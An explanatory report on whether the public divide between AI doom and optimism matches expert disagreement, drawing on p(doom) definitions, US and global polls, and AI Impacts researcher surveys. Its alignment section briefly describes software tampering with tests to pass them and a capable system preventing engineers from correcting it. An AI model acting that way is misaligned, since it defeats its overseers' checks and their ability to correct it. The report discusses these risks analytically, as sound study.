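# Does the public divide between AI doom and AI optimism reflect a real disagreement among experts?

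## What would it mean for the public divide to reflect expert disagreement?

Public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is often between people who expect it to end in catastrophe and people who expect it to bring prosperity. Journalists call the pessimists "doomers" and the optimists "boosters". Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), a typical case, pairs Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls the warning nonsense.

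Readers of such articles may well conclude that experts are divided, and perhaps that the public has split along the same line. But "experts are divided" can describe several situations. Specialists might fall into two camps of similar size, which would give a layperson reason to treat the matter as open. Nearly all of them might hold similar views while a few prominent ones disagree, in which case the two-sided format is misleading. Or they might agree about the danger and disagree only about regulation, in which case more research on the danger would not settle the disagreement.

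### Catastrophe and everyday harm

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) argues that a definition limited to extinction would be too narrow. Greaves gives the examples of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation. People would survive in both cases, but humanity would lose most of what its future might have held.

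Greaves found no uniform usage of the term. Several of the competing definitions depend on how much of the future's value an event destroys, so people with different values can classify the same event differently. If intelligent, feeling machines replaced humanity and flourished, someone who cares about well-being wherever it occurs might not call that a catastrophe, while someone who cares about human beings in particular certainly would. Permanence is also hard to establish, because nobody living just after a takeover could be certain that it would last.

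Most of the harms that people already associate with AI are far smaller. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, rank AI risks by severity. Individual and local harms, such as biased hiring software, leaked personal data or a self-driving car crash, are at the bottom. They define a catastrophic risk as one that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population or more but from which people could recover, and an existential risk as one from which they could not. Job loss and misinformation usually belong near the bottom, but Grey and Segerie count unemployment that destabilises whole economies and disinformation that wrecks democratic institutions as possible catastrophes.

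Harms also differ in their causes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, separates malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks that arise as a society comes to depend on AI. It classes labour market effects as a systemic risk and loss of control as a malfunction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as advanced AI systems operating outside human control, with no clear path for people to regain it.

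These distinctions make some people hard to classify as doomers or boosters. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, for example, the technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) worries less about AI exterminating humanity than about some people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others. Franzen would presumably tell a pollster that AI is dangerous, but answer something close to no if asked whether it will end the human race.

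### Alignment, AGI and superintelligence

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the 2026 safety report's description of misaligned systems as having "goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society more broadly". Even without malice, a system may follow its instructions literally but defeat their purpose, as when software rewarded for passing tests learns to tamper with them. In a weak system this is a nuisance that engineers can fix, but the existential worry is about a system capable enough to stop them from fixing it.

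Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Neither term has a precise boundary, and AGI in particular has caused much confusion. In 2023, a research team announced that it had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), critics largely accepted the team's account of what the model did but disputed whether this counted as general intelligence. Opinions are no closer now. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that some commentators deny that anyone will ever build AGI, while Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has speculated that some commercial models already amount to a kind of AGI.

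Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collected existing definitions of artificial general intelligence in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation. One definition covers systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A stricter one requires systems to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A related term, "transformative AI", refers to AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, regardless of what the system can do.

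Sarma and colleagues also distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, perhaps inside one company; when businesses and households use it widely; and when it measurably changes productivity, employment or security. These dates can be decades apart. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, although software spreads much faster than electric motors did. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will arrive, while economists tend to forecast its effects. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

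### What a p(doom) figure means

P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. It is a judgement, because there are no past catastrophes from which to calculate it, as an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire from past fires. Published figures range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy), both computer scientists, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

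The figures do not all answer the same question. The online essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several meanings, among them the probability that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, the probability that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the probability that people die shortly after someone builds AGI. The last is a conditional probability: it takes AGI for granted and leaves aside how likely AGI is. If one ignores catastrophes caused by weaker systems, the relation between the quantities is simple:

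probability of catastrophe this century = probability of AGI this century × probability of catastrophe this century if AGI arrives

Two people can agree on how dangerous AGI would be and still have very different p(doom)s. Suppose both think that AGI, once built, would carry a 20% chance of catastrophe. If one gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving this century and the other gives it a 10% chance, their p(doom)s are 18% and 2%. Their disagreement is about the pace of technology. People can also reach the same p(doom) from different beliefs. Someone who thinks AGI is unlikely (20%) but almost certainly fatal (90%) also arrives at 18%, despite disagreeing with the first person about both AGI's likelihood and its danger.

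Vagueness about the word "doom" causes a similar problem. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* imagined a conversation between Alice, who reports 90%, and Bob, who reports 5%. Alice means that humanity will probably lose power over its future. Bob means that AI will probably not kill everyone. He also expects humanity to lose power, but he considers that an acceptable tradeoff for the technology. Someone comparing their numbers would think they disagree about the facts, when they hardly do, and would miss their serious disagreement about what is worth wanting.

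### Who counts as an expert

No established profession specializes in the future of AI, so "expert" covers several groups with different knowledge. The largest group is AI researchers, meaning people who publish or work in AI, whatever their speciality. They know how the systems work and where they fail, but many study a narrow problem such as image recognition or chip efficiency, and their work gives them no more reason than other scientists have to think about human extinction.

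AI safety researchers are a small subgroup whose main work is reducing risks from AI. One reason to treat them separately is that they are more familiar with the core concepts of AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes many AI experts as highly skilled in machine learning but with limited exposure to those concepts. This doesn't establish that the safety researchers are right, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to choose the field. Their concern may be a cause of their expertise as well as a result of it.

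Superforecasters qualify differently, through a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, usually on politics or economics. Most are not AI specialists. They have shown that they can weigh evidence and assign sensible probabilities to events, but they did so on well-defined questions whose answers were soon known. Sarma and colleagues caution that accuracy on such questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented transformation. They add that AI researchers have no track record in predicting AGI either.

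Then there are scholars of technology and society, including economists, historians, sociologists and lawyers. Whether AI leads to catastrophe depends partly on how firms compete and how governments respond, and a specialist in neural networks has no special authority on either. The senior advisers to the 2026 safety report include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson as well as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. A headline about what "experts" believe could refer to any of these groups, and their views may differ.

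### Median, mean and spread

Reports on expert opinion usually reduce many answers to one number, such as the mean (the sum of the answers divided by how many there are) or the median (the middle answer when they are ranked from lowest to highest). The spread, which is how far apart the answers are, bears most directly on disagreement.

If ten experts each put the probability of catastrophe at 5%, their mean estimate is 5%. The mean is also 5% if nine of them say 0.1% and one says 49.1%. A newspaper could truthfully report in either case that experts see a 5% risk on average. But the experts agree only in the first case. In the second, nine are nearly unconcerned and one thinks the odds of catastrophe are close to even.

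The median distinguishes these groups because it is 5% for one and 0.1% for the other. But it can also mislead when experts are split. If five experts in another invented group say 0.1% and five say 9.9%, the median is 5%, even though no expert gave an estimate near 5%.

| Ten invented experts | Mean | Median | Lowest and highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% and 5% |
| Nine say 0.1%, one says 49.1% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% and 49.1% |
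| Five say 0.1%, five say 9.9% | 5% | 5% | 0.1% and 9.9% |

When the number of answers is even, the median is halfway between the middle two, which here are 0.1% and 9.9%. The evenly split group therefore has the same mean and median as the unanimous one, although nobody in it believes 5%. Only the full distribution of answers shows the two camps. Whether the mean or the median is the better single figure depends on its purpose. The median describes a typical member and isn't affected by how far the extreme answers are from the rest. The mean gives weight to a minority that sees great danger, which is useful if the minority may be right, but one careless answer can move the result.

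### Kinds of disagreement

Some disputes about AI concern facts and probabilities, such as whether present methods can produce AGI or how hard it will be to align. Evidence could in principle settle these, though perhaps not in time to be useful. Disputes about definitions should end once people state their terms. So should disputes that come from different time horizons, since one person thinking of the next ten years and another thinking of the next two centuries can give very different probabilities without contradicting each other.

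Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement among experts. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timing and risk.

People can agree on every fact and still disagree because their values differ. Two people may both accept a 5% chance of catastrophe and a good chance of curing major diseases, but disagree about whether to take the risk because one gives more weight to patients alive today and the other to future generations. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but weigh security against innovation differently.

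Whether someone supports AI regulation is poor evidence of how much danger they see, because it also depends on what they think the regulation would achieve. Someone who fears catastrophe may oppose a national pause in AI development because they think rival countries would carry on. And someone with a p(doom) of 2% may support the same safety tests as someone with a p(doom) of 50%.

### Four tests

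For the public divide to reflect a real disagreement among experts, the answer to each of four questions would have to be yes.

1. Is the public in two camps? It is not enough that some people worry and others do not. Opinions would have to bunch towards opposite ends, with few people in between, and hope and fear would have to exclude each other. A person who expects both better medicine and serious danger belongs to neither camp.

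2. Are experts in two camps? The same standard applies to them, and it matters where the line runs. A gap between AI safety researchers and economists would be a different finding from a split inside each profession.

3. Do both groups answer the same question? If members of the public have jobs and misinformation in mind while experts argue about extinction, the two divisions may look alike and have little to do with each other. The same is true if experts argue about the coming century and the public about the next few years.

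4. Does public opinion follow expert opinion? Two groups can divide in similar ways by coincidence. People may take their views of AI from their politics, their experience at work or their distrust of technology companies. For expert opinion to be the source, people would need at least a rough idea of what experts think, and their own views would have to shift when they learned more about it. Influence can also run the other way, when an editor who expects a fight between two sides goes looking for one expert from each.

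## Is the public split into two camps on AI danger?

The most detailed polls of the public come from the United States, and they do not show two opposing camps. Many Americans are worried about AI, many others give a mixed answer, and few are enthusiastic. The share who fear extinction depends heavily on what the pollster asks.

### Polls about human extinction

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The headline figure of 73% combines the first two groups.

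In an online poll for the news site Politico on 13–15 September, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults about the size of the risk. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). The remaining 15% or so presumably had no opinion.

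Two other polls measured how many people see human extinction from AI as a serious risk, which is a stronger view than concern. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, and a third saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

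| Source | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico poll, in The Express Tribune | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 38% |
| ABC News | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Jain | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
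| Politico poll, in The Express Tribune | "Almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity | 17% |

Some of this range comes from differences in who was polled and when. The Argument polled only registered voters, before several heads of AI companies issued public warnings in September. But the Politico poll alone can produce figures from 17% to 63%, depending on which answers a journalist adds together.

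### What "concerned" measures

How concerned people are about an event depends on how likely they think it is, how bad it would be, and how much it occupies them. A passenger who learned that their plane had a 1% chance of crashing would be very concerned but would still expect to land safely. Similarly, a person whose p(doom) is 1% may honestly tell a Quinnipiac pollster that they are very concerned. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% who expects any catastrophe to come long after their own death may be only somewhat concerned.

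The 73% therefore cannot be turned into a probability. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, a comparison of AI polls for Our World in Data, Roser (2026) concludes from it that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is fair if "a risk" means any probability above zero. But the 73% does not show how large they think the risk is, and the phrase "could potentially" in Quinnipiac's question makes it easy for people to express concern about something they do not expect to happen.

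Politico's scale comes closer to measuring probability, but "significant" and "moderate" mean different percentages to different people. Some respondents who chose "almost certain" may have meant that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, and others that it will almost certainly become powerful enough to do so. A pollster would have to ask for a percentage and a date to learn the public's p(doom).

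People's political priorities are another reason not to read these answers as firm forecasts. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought so and did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. So only about 2% of voters thought extinction likely and named AI, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction. That share is hardly higher than the 6% of all voters who named AI.

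Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. Voters may also doubt that any politician could do much about it. Some may have said "likely" to express unease, without thinking through the prediction. The poll results don't show which of these explanations are right, but someone who had really concluded that humanity was likely to die out would probably rank the subject higher.

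### How extinction ranks among other worries

Extinction came last among the risks that ABC News reported. Among respondents, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, 54% that it would increase economic inequality, and 33% that it would cause extinction. These figures rank the risks by likelihood, so someone who thinks hacking much more probable than extinction may still consider extinction the more important danger.

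Americans are also more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents doing so, by 52% to 33% in a Quinnipiac University poll. Someone in the larger group might be thinking of terrorists with an engineered virus or of a neighbour with a fake video, so the answer doesn't separate existential risks from lesser ones.

Concern about losing control of AI is more prominent when people are asked what government should do. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran on 24–28 September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota who responded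 to the poll, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, the film in which robots try to exterminate humanity, and said he did not know where AI would end up.

### Middle answers and extreme answers

Answers to general questions about AI show more clearly whether opinion has split. Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 and found more negative than positive views in every one. But the share of people in the middle depended on whether the survey offered a middle option. When the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 3,488 adults in June how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. The polling organisation Gallup (2026) asked with Bentley University whether AI does more harm or more good, and 52%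 said equal amounts of each, 39% said more harm, and 9% said more good.

Respondents to the ABC News poll split more evenly, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 42% calling it good. Asked about AI's effect on them personally, 50% said good and 49% said bad. But only 2% called AI extremely good for society and 17% extremely bad, so about four in five chose a milder answer. On the personal question, the shares were similar, at 3% and 15%. People who might have said "both" had to pick a side, and most presumably did so without much conviction.

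Scales with a midpoint and two degrees on either side best show how opinion is spread. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July survey of 1,320 adults about AI's likely effect on the United States over ten years. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports a May survey that asked 1,000 people whether they agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey that asked 1,007 likely voters whether they were more excited about AI's growth or more concerned about its risks.

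| Percentage giving each answer | Strongly positive | Mildly positive | Middle | Mildly negative | Strongly negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: effect on the country | 8 | 10 | 35 | 18 | 21 | 8 |
| Verasight: benefits outweigh risks | 8 | 27 | 27 | 25 | 13 | not offered |
| AI Policy Institute: excited or concerned | 5 | 13 | 19 | 22 | 34 | 6 |

None of the three surveys has a cluster of answers at each end. In Verasight's, nearly 80% of people chose one of the three central categories. Annenberg's has a large middle group and a smaller group of strong pessimists. In the AI Policy Institute's, answers are concentrated at the concerned end. No more than 8% of people are at the positive end in any of the three, so few members of the public resemble the AI boosters in newspaper articles.

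A middle answer may mean that someone has weighed hopes against fears, or that they have hardly thought about AI. Annenberg's 35% probably includes both kinds of people, since about a quarter of its respondents had heard little or nothing about AI. Annenberg interviewed most of its respondents twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 that the first answer did not help predict the second. A correlation of this size indicates that people do have views on AI, but that many of those views are not fixed.

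### Hope and fear in the same person

Many Americans expect AI to do good in one area and harm in another. In Annenberg's surveys, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one. The figures were 12% and 58% for employment, and 6% and 69% for personal privacy.

The 57% who are hopeful about medical research and the 69% who are pessimistic about privacy add up to 126%, so at least about 26% must hold both views. The true overlap is probably much larger, because it would be that small only if everyone who is not hopeful about medicine were pessimistic about privacy. Annenberg asked about medicine in its spring survey and about privacy in its summer one, so this calculation assumes that opinion did not change much in between.

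In September, 34% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll expected AI to do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives, and 73% were concerned about human survival. These figures add up to 107%, so at least 7% of respondents must have given both answers. That is at least a fifth of the people who expected AI to do them more good than harm.

Other polls found similar mixtures of hope and worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes Americans as optimistic about scientific advances from AI but concerned about jobs, and most of them worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adult citizens choose any number of words for their feelings about AI. The most popular was "cautious" (54%), which a hopeful person could choose as easily as a fearful one, while 47% chose "concerned" and 38% chose "skeptical".

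People's views also depend on how AI is used, so labeling them "for" or "against" AI leaves out much of what they think. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that Americans were most willing to let AI translate for patients and least willing to let it decide insurance claims. For tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable with AI and 30% were comfortable.

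### Slowing down or stopping

The public is closer to agreement about the speed of development. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI is developing too fast, 27% that the pace is about right and 8% that it is too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar result for February, with 63% saying "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. Very few Americans want faster progress, although people who hold that view are prominent in public debate.

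Support for a halt is less certain than dissatisfaction with the pace, and it depends on the alternatives offered. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. In the Politico poll, 48% chose a pause and 31% preferred continued development. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. The polls also differ in date and sample, but worry about AI was, if anything, rising over this period, so that trend cannot explain why support for a halt was lowest in one of the latest polls.

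The AI Policy Institute varied the alternatives within a single survey, which makes it easier to see how the options affect the answers. When the choice was between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, voters preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. When the choice was between a ban and mandatory safety standards, they preferred the standards by 66% to 21%. A poll with only the first question would have made most voters look like supporters of a ban, even though most preferred regulation that stopped short of one.

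### Samples and sponsors

How a pollster finds respondents can affect the results as much as the question does. A probability sample starts from randomly chosen addresses or telephone numbers, so nearly everyone has some chance of selection. Anyone can join an opt-in panel, usually for small rewards, and some members answer carelessly. Roser left opt-in polls out of the comparison for this reason, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a probability sample, the figure was 3%.

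Sponsors matter because they choose the questions. Pew gets most of its money from a charitable foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, and takes no policy positions. Quinnipiac and Annenberg poll on behalf of universities. ABC News, The Washington Post, CBS News, the Associated Press and Politico are news organisations, which benefit from striking results but have no obvious reason to favour one side on AI. The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute both promote stronger safeguards, so their figures on regulation need care, particularly where the wording presents safeguards attractively. Their findings can still be reliable. The AI Policy Institute's share of concerned voters, 56%, is close to the 52% that Pew found among all adults in the same month.

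### Party, age, sex and use of AI

Americans disagree about AI along party lines, but less than about many other subjects, and the more concerned party has changed from Republicans to Democrats. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51%. In June 2026 Pew found 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned. After a survey in October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) described AI as "not a polarized issue".

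This may be changing. Around the start of June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, after the warnings from company heads and President Donald Trump's rejection of them, the AP-NORC poll found that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought so. Differences in the pollsters' methods may explain part of the change. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reports a wide gap in September, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

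The partisan gap over extinction is smaller. In the ABC News poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of it. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain. They disagreed more about the response, with 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanting to pause development. Party seems to affect what people want done about the danger somewhat more than whether they think there is a danger.

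Polls conflict on whether older or younger people are more worried about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. ABC News found the reverse, with 65% of adults under 30 calling AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over. Annenberg's respondents under 30 were also more pessimistic than its oldest respondents. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, about the same share as among those 65 and over.

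The AI Policy Institute surveyed only likely voters and used opt-in panels, while Pew, Annenberg and ABC News used probability samples. Young people who answer online surveys for rewards may well be more comfortable with technology than others their age, so the probability samples deserve more weight here. The same caution applies to the AI Policy Institute's finding that 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited, though none of the probability samples shows the opposite pattern.

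People who use AI often are more hopeful about it than people who don't. Among heavy users in the Annenberg survey, 29% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and 29% a negative one. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, the figures were 9% and 54%. The survey cannot show whether using AI reassures people or people who distrust AI avoid it. But the two groups were about equally pessimistic about jobs (57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users) and privacy (69% and 68%).

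### Other countries

Americans' views on AI are not typical of the world. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries in a Gallup study, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI. Among adults who had heard of AI, majorities in 25 countries expected it to improve their daily lives, and majorities in 18 expected it to benefit their country.

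*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) also reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Within the United States, by contrast, heavy users are more hopeful, so familiarity with AI can't fully explain either pattern. People in poorer countries may see more to gain from better medicine and schooling, and people in rich countries may feel they have more to lose.

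Even so, people in the hopeful countries also worry about AI. A separate Pew survey in 37 countries found a mix of concern and excitement about AI in general, and pessimism about its effects on employment and economic inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

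## What do AI researchers say about the risk of catastrophe?

Two large surveys suggest that many AI researchers think a catastrophe is possible, but few name it as their main worry. In October 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts asked researchers for probabilities, and more than a third of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the summer of 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers to name the one thing that worried them most, and only about 3% mentioned existential risk. These results are compatible because a researcher may think a disaster possible but worry more about something else.

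### Who took part in the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a Berkeley, California, organization with a particular interest in existential risk, surveyed AI researchers from 5 to 24 October 2023. It approached people who had published peer-reviewed work in the previous year at any of five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in a leading journal (JMLR). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers. The journal version came out in October 2025, when the opinions were two years old.

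To keep the survey short, most questions went to a random subset of respondents. But everyone received a question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, then assign probabilities totaling 100% to five outcomes for humanity: extremely good (such as a rapid increase in human flourishing), mildly good, neutral, mildly bad, and extremely bad (such as human extinction).

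The answers are therefore conditional on HLMI, just as some p(doom) figures are conditional on AGI. They also have no deadline.

Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, which did not ask them to assume HLMI. The first was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was about the probability of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI systems. The third, new in 2023, repeated the first but limited it to the next 100 years.

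### How likely they think an extremely bad outcome is

The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5%. The mean was higher, at 9%, because a minority gave much larger figures. Among respondents, 58% gave at least 5%, and 38% gave at least 10%. The direct questions produced somewhat higher estimates, with medians of 5% or 10%.

| Question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey | Respondents | Share giving at least 10% |
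|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact of HLMI is extremely bad | 2,704 | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

These answers are rough estimates. More respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI advances in general, even though the general risk includes the specific one and so must be at least as likely. Different people answered the two questions and the gap is small, so chance may explain it. Naming a specific cause may also make a disaster easier to imagine.

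Even so, the four results are close enough to rule out some interpretations. Estimates did not fall when the question named extinction and permanent disempowerment instead of "extremely bad" outcomes, so respondents were not thinking mainly of lesser disasters when they answered the broader question. The 100-year limit made only a modest difference, so most of those who see a danger do not place it only in the very distant future.

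### Optimists who see a serious risk

Most of the researchers (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Of the 68% of respondents who were optimists, 48% saw at least a 5% risk of an extremely bad outcome. These optimists made up about a third of all respondents and more than half of the 58% who saw a risk that large.

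A hypothetical researcher might assign a 25% probability to extremely good outcomes from AI, 35% to good, 20% to neutral, 14% to bad and 6% to extremely bad. One journalist could accurately report that this researcher thinks AI is three times as likely to turn out well as badly. Another could accurately report that the researcher sees a more than one in twenty chance of catastrophe. The two articles might seem to come from opposite sides of the debate.

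Researchers were similarly divided about other people's fears. Of 671 researchers, 55% said that concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher with that view could still see some danger, for instance if they think people worry about the wrong machines or expect disaster too soon.

Grace and colleagues also asked about a version of the alignment problem, Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. A larger share, 70%, thought society should prioritise safety research as a whole more than it did.

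### Changes since 2016

AI Impacts ran similar surveys in 2016 and between 12 June and 3 August 2022.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of extremely good outcomes | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of extremely bad outcomes | not given | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving extremely bad outcomes at least 10% | not given | 48% | 38% |
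| Share wanting more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The typical researcher's estimate of the probability of catastrophe did not change over these seven years, but the typical estimate for an extremely good outcome halved. Support for safety research grew considerably, even though the typical researcher had not become more pessimistic about extinction. Researchers also rated Russell's problem as more important and more difficult than they had in 2016.

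Researchers' mean estimate of an extremely bad outcome fell between 2022 and 2023, even though they came to expect HLMI much sooner. In the same period, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and many prominent people signed public letters warning about AI. Part of the fall may come from the sample, since only 559 people answered this question in 2022 and AI Impacts invited people who had published at just two of the six venues that year. However, Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two.

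In a separate 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarise, the median probability for extremely bad outcomes was lower, at 2%. The survey covered 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. In all of these surveys, the typical researcher considered catastrophe possible but not likely.

The 2023 answers predate the much more capable systems of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer evidence, and Katja Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon".

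### How fast researchers want AI to advance

In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 5% chose much slower progress, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. Overall, 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster, but about four in five chose the current speed or somewhat slower or faster progress.

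Respondents had to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so they did not have to worry that rivals would carry on. Some of the 35% might therefore oppose a slowdown that applied only to their own country.

Opinion may have moved since then. Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems), compared with 35% in 2023.

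The two figures are not directly comparable, though. One concerns frontier development and the other AI progress overall, and a researcher might want the leading companies to slow down but welcome faster progress in AI for medicine or weather forecasting. "Slowing or stopping" also combines a moderate position with a drastic one, and polls of the American public show that support for a halt can fall sharply when people have a milder option. The new majority would be good evidence of a change of mind only if the two surveys had offered similar researchers similar choices.

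### What worries researchers most

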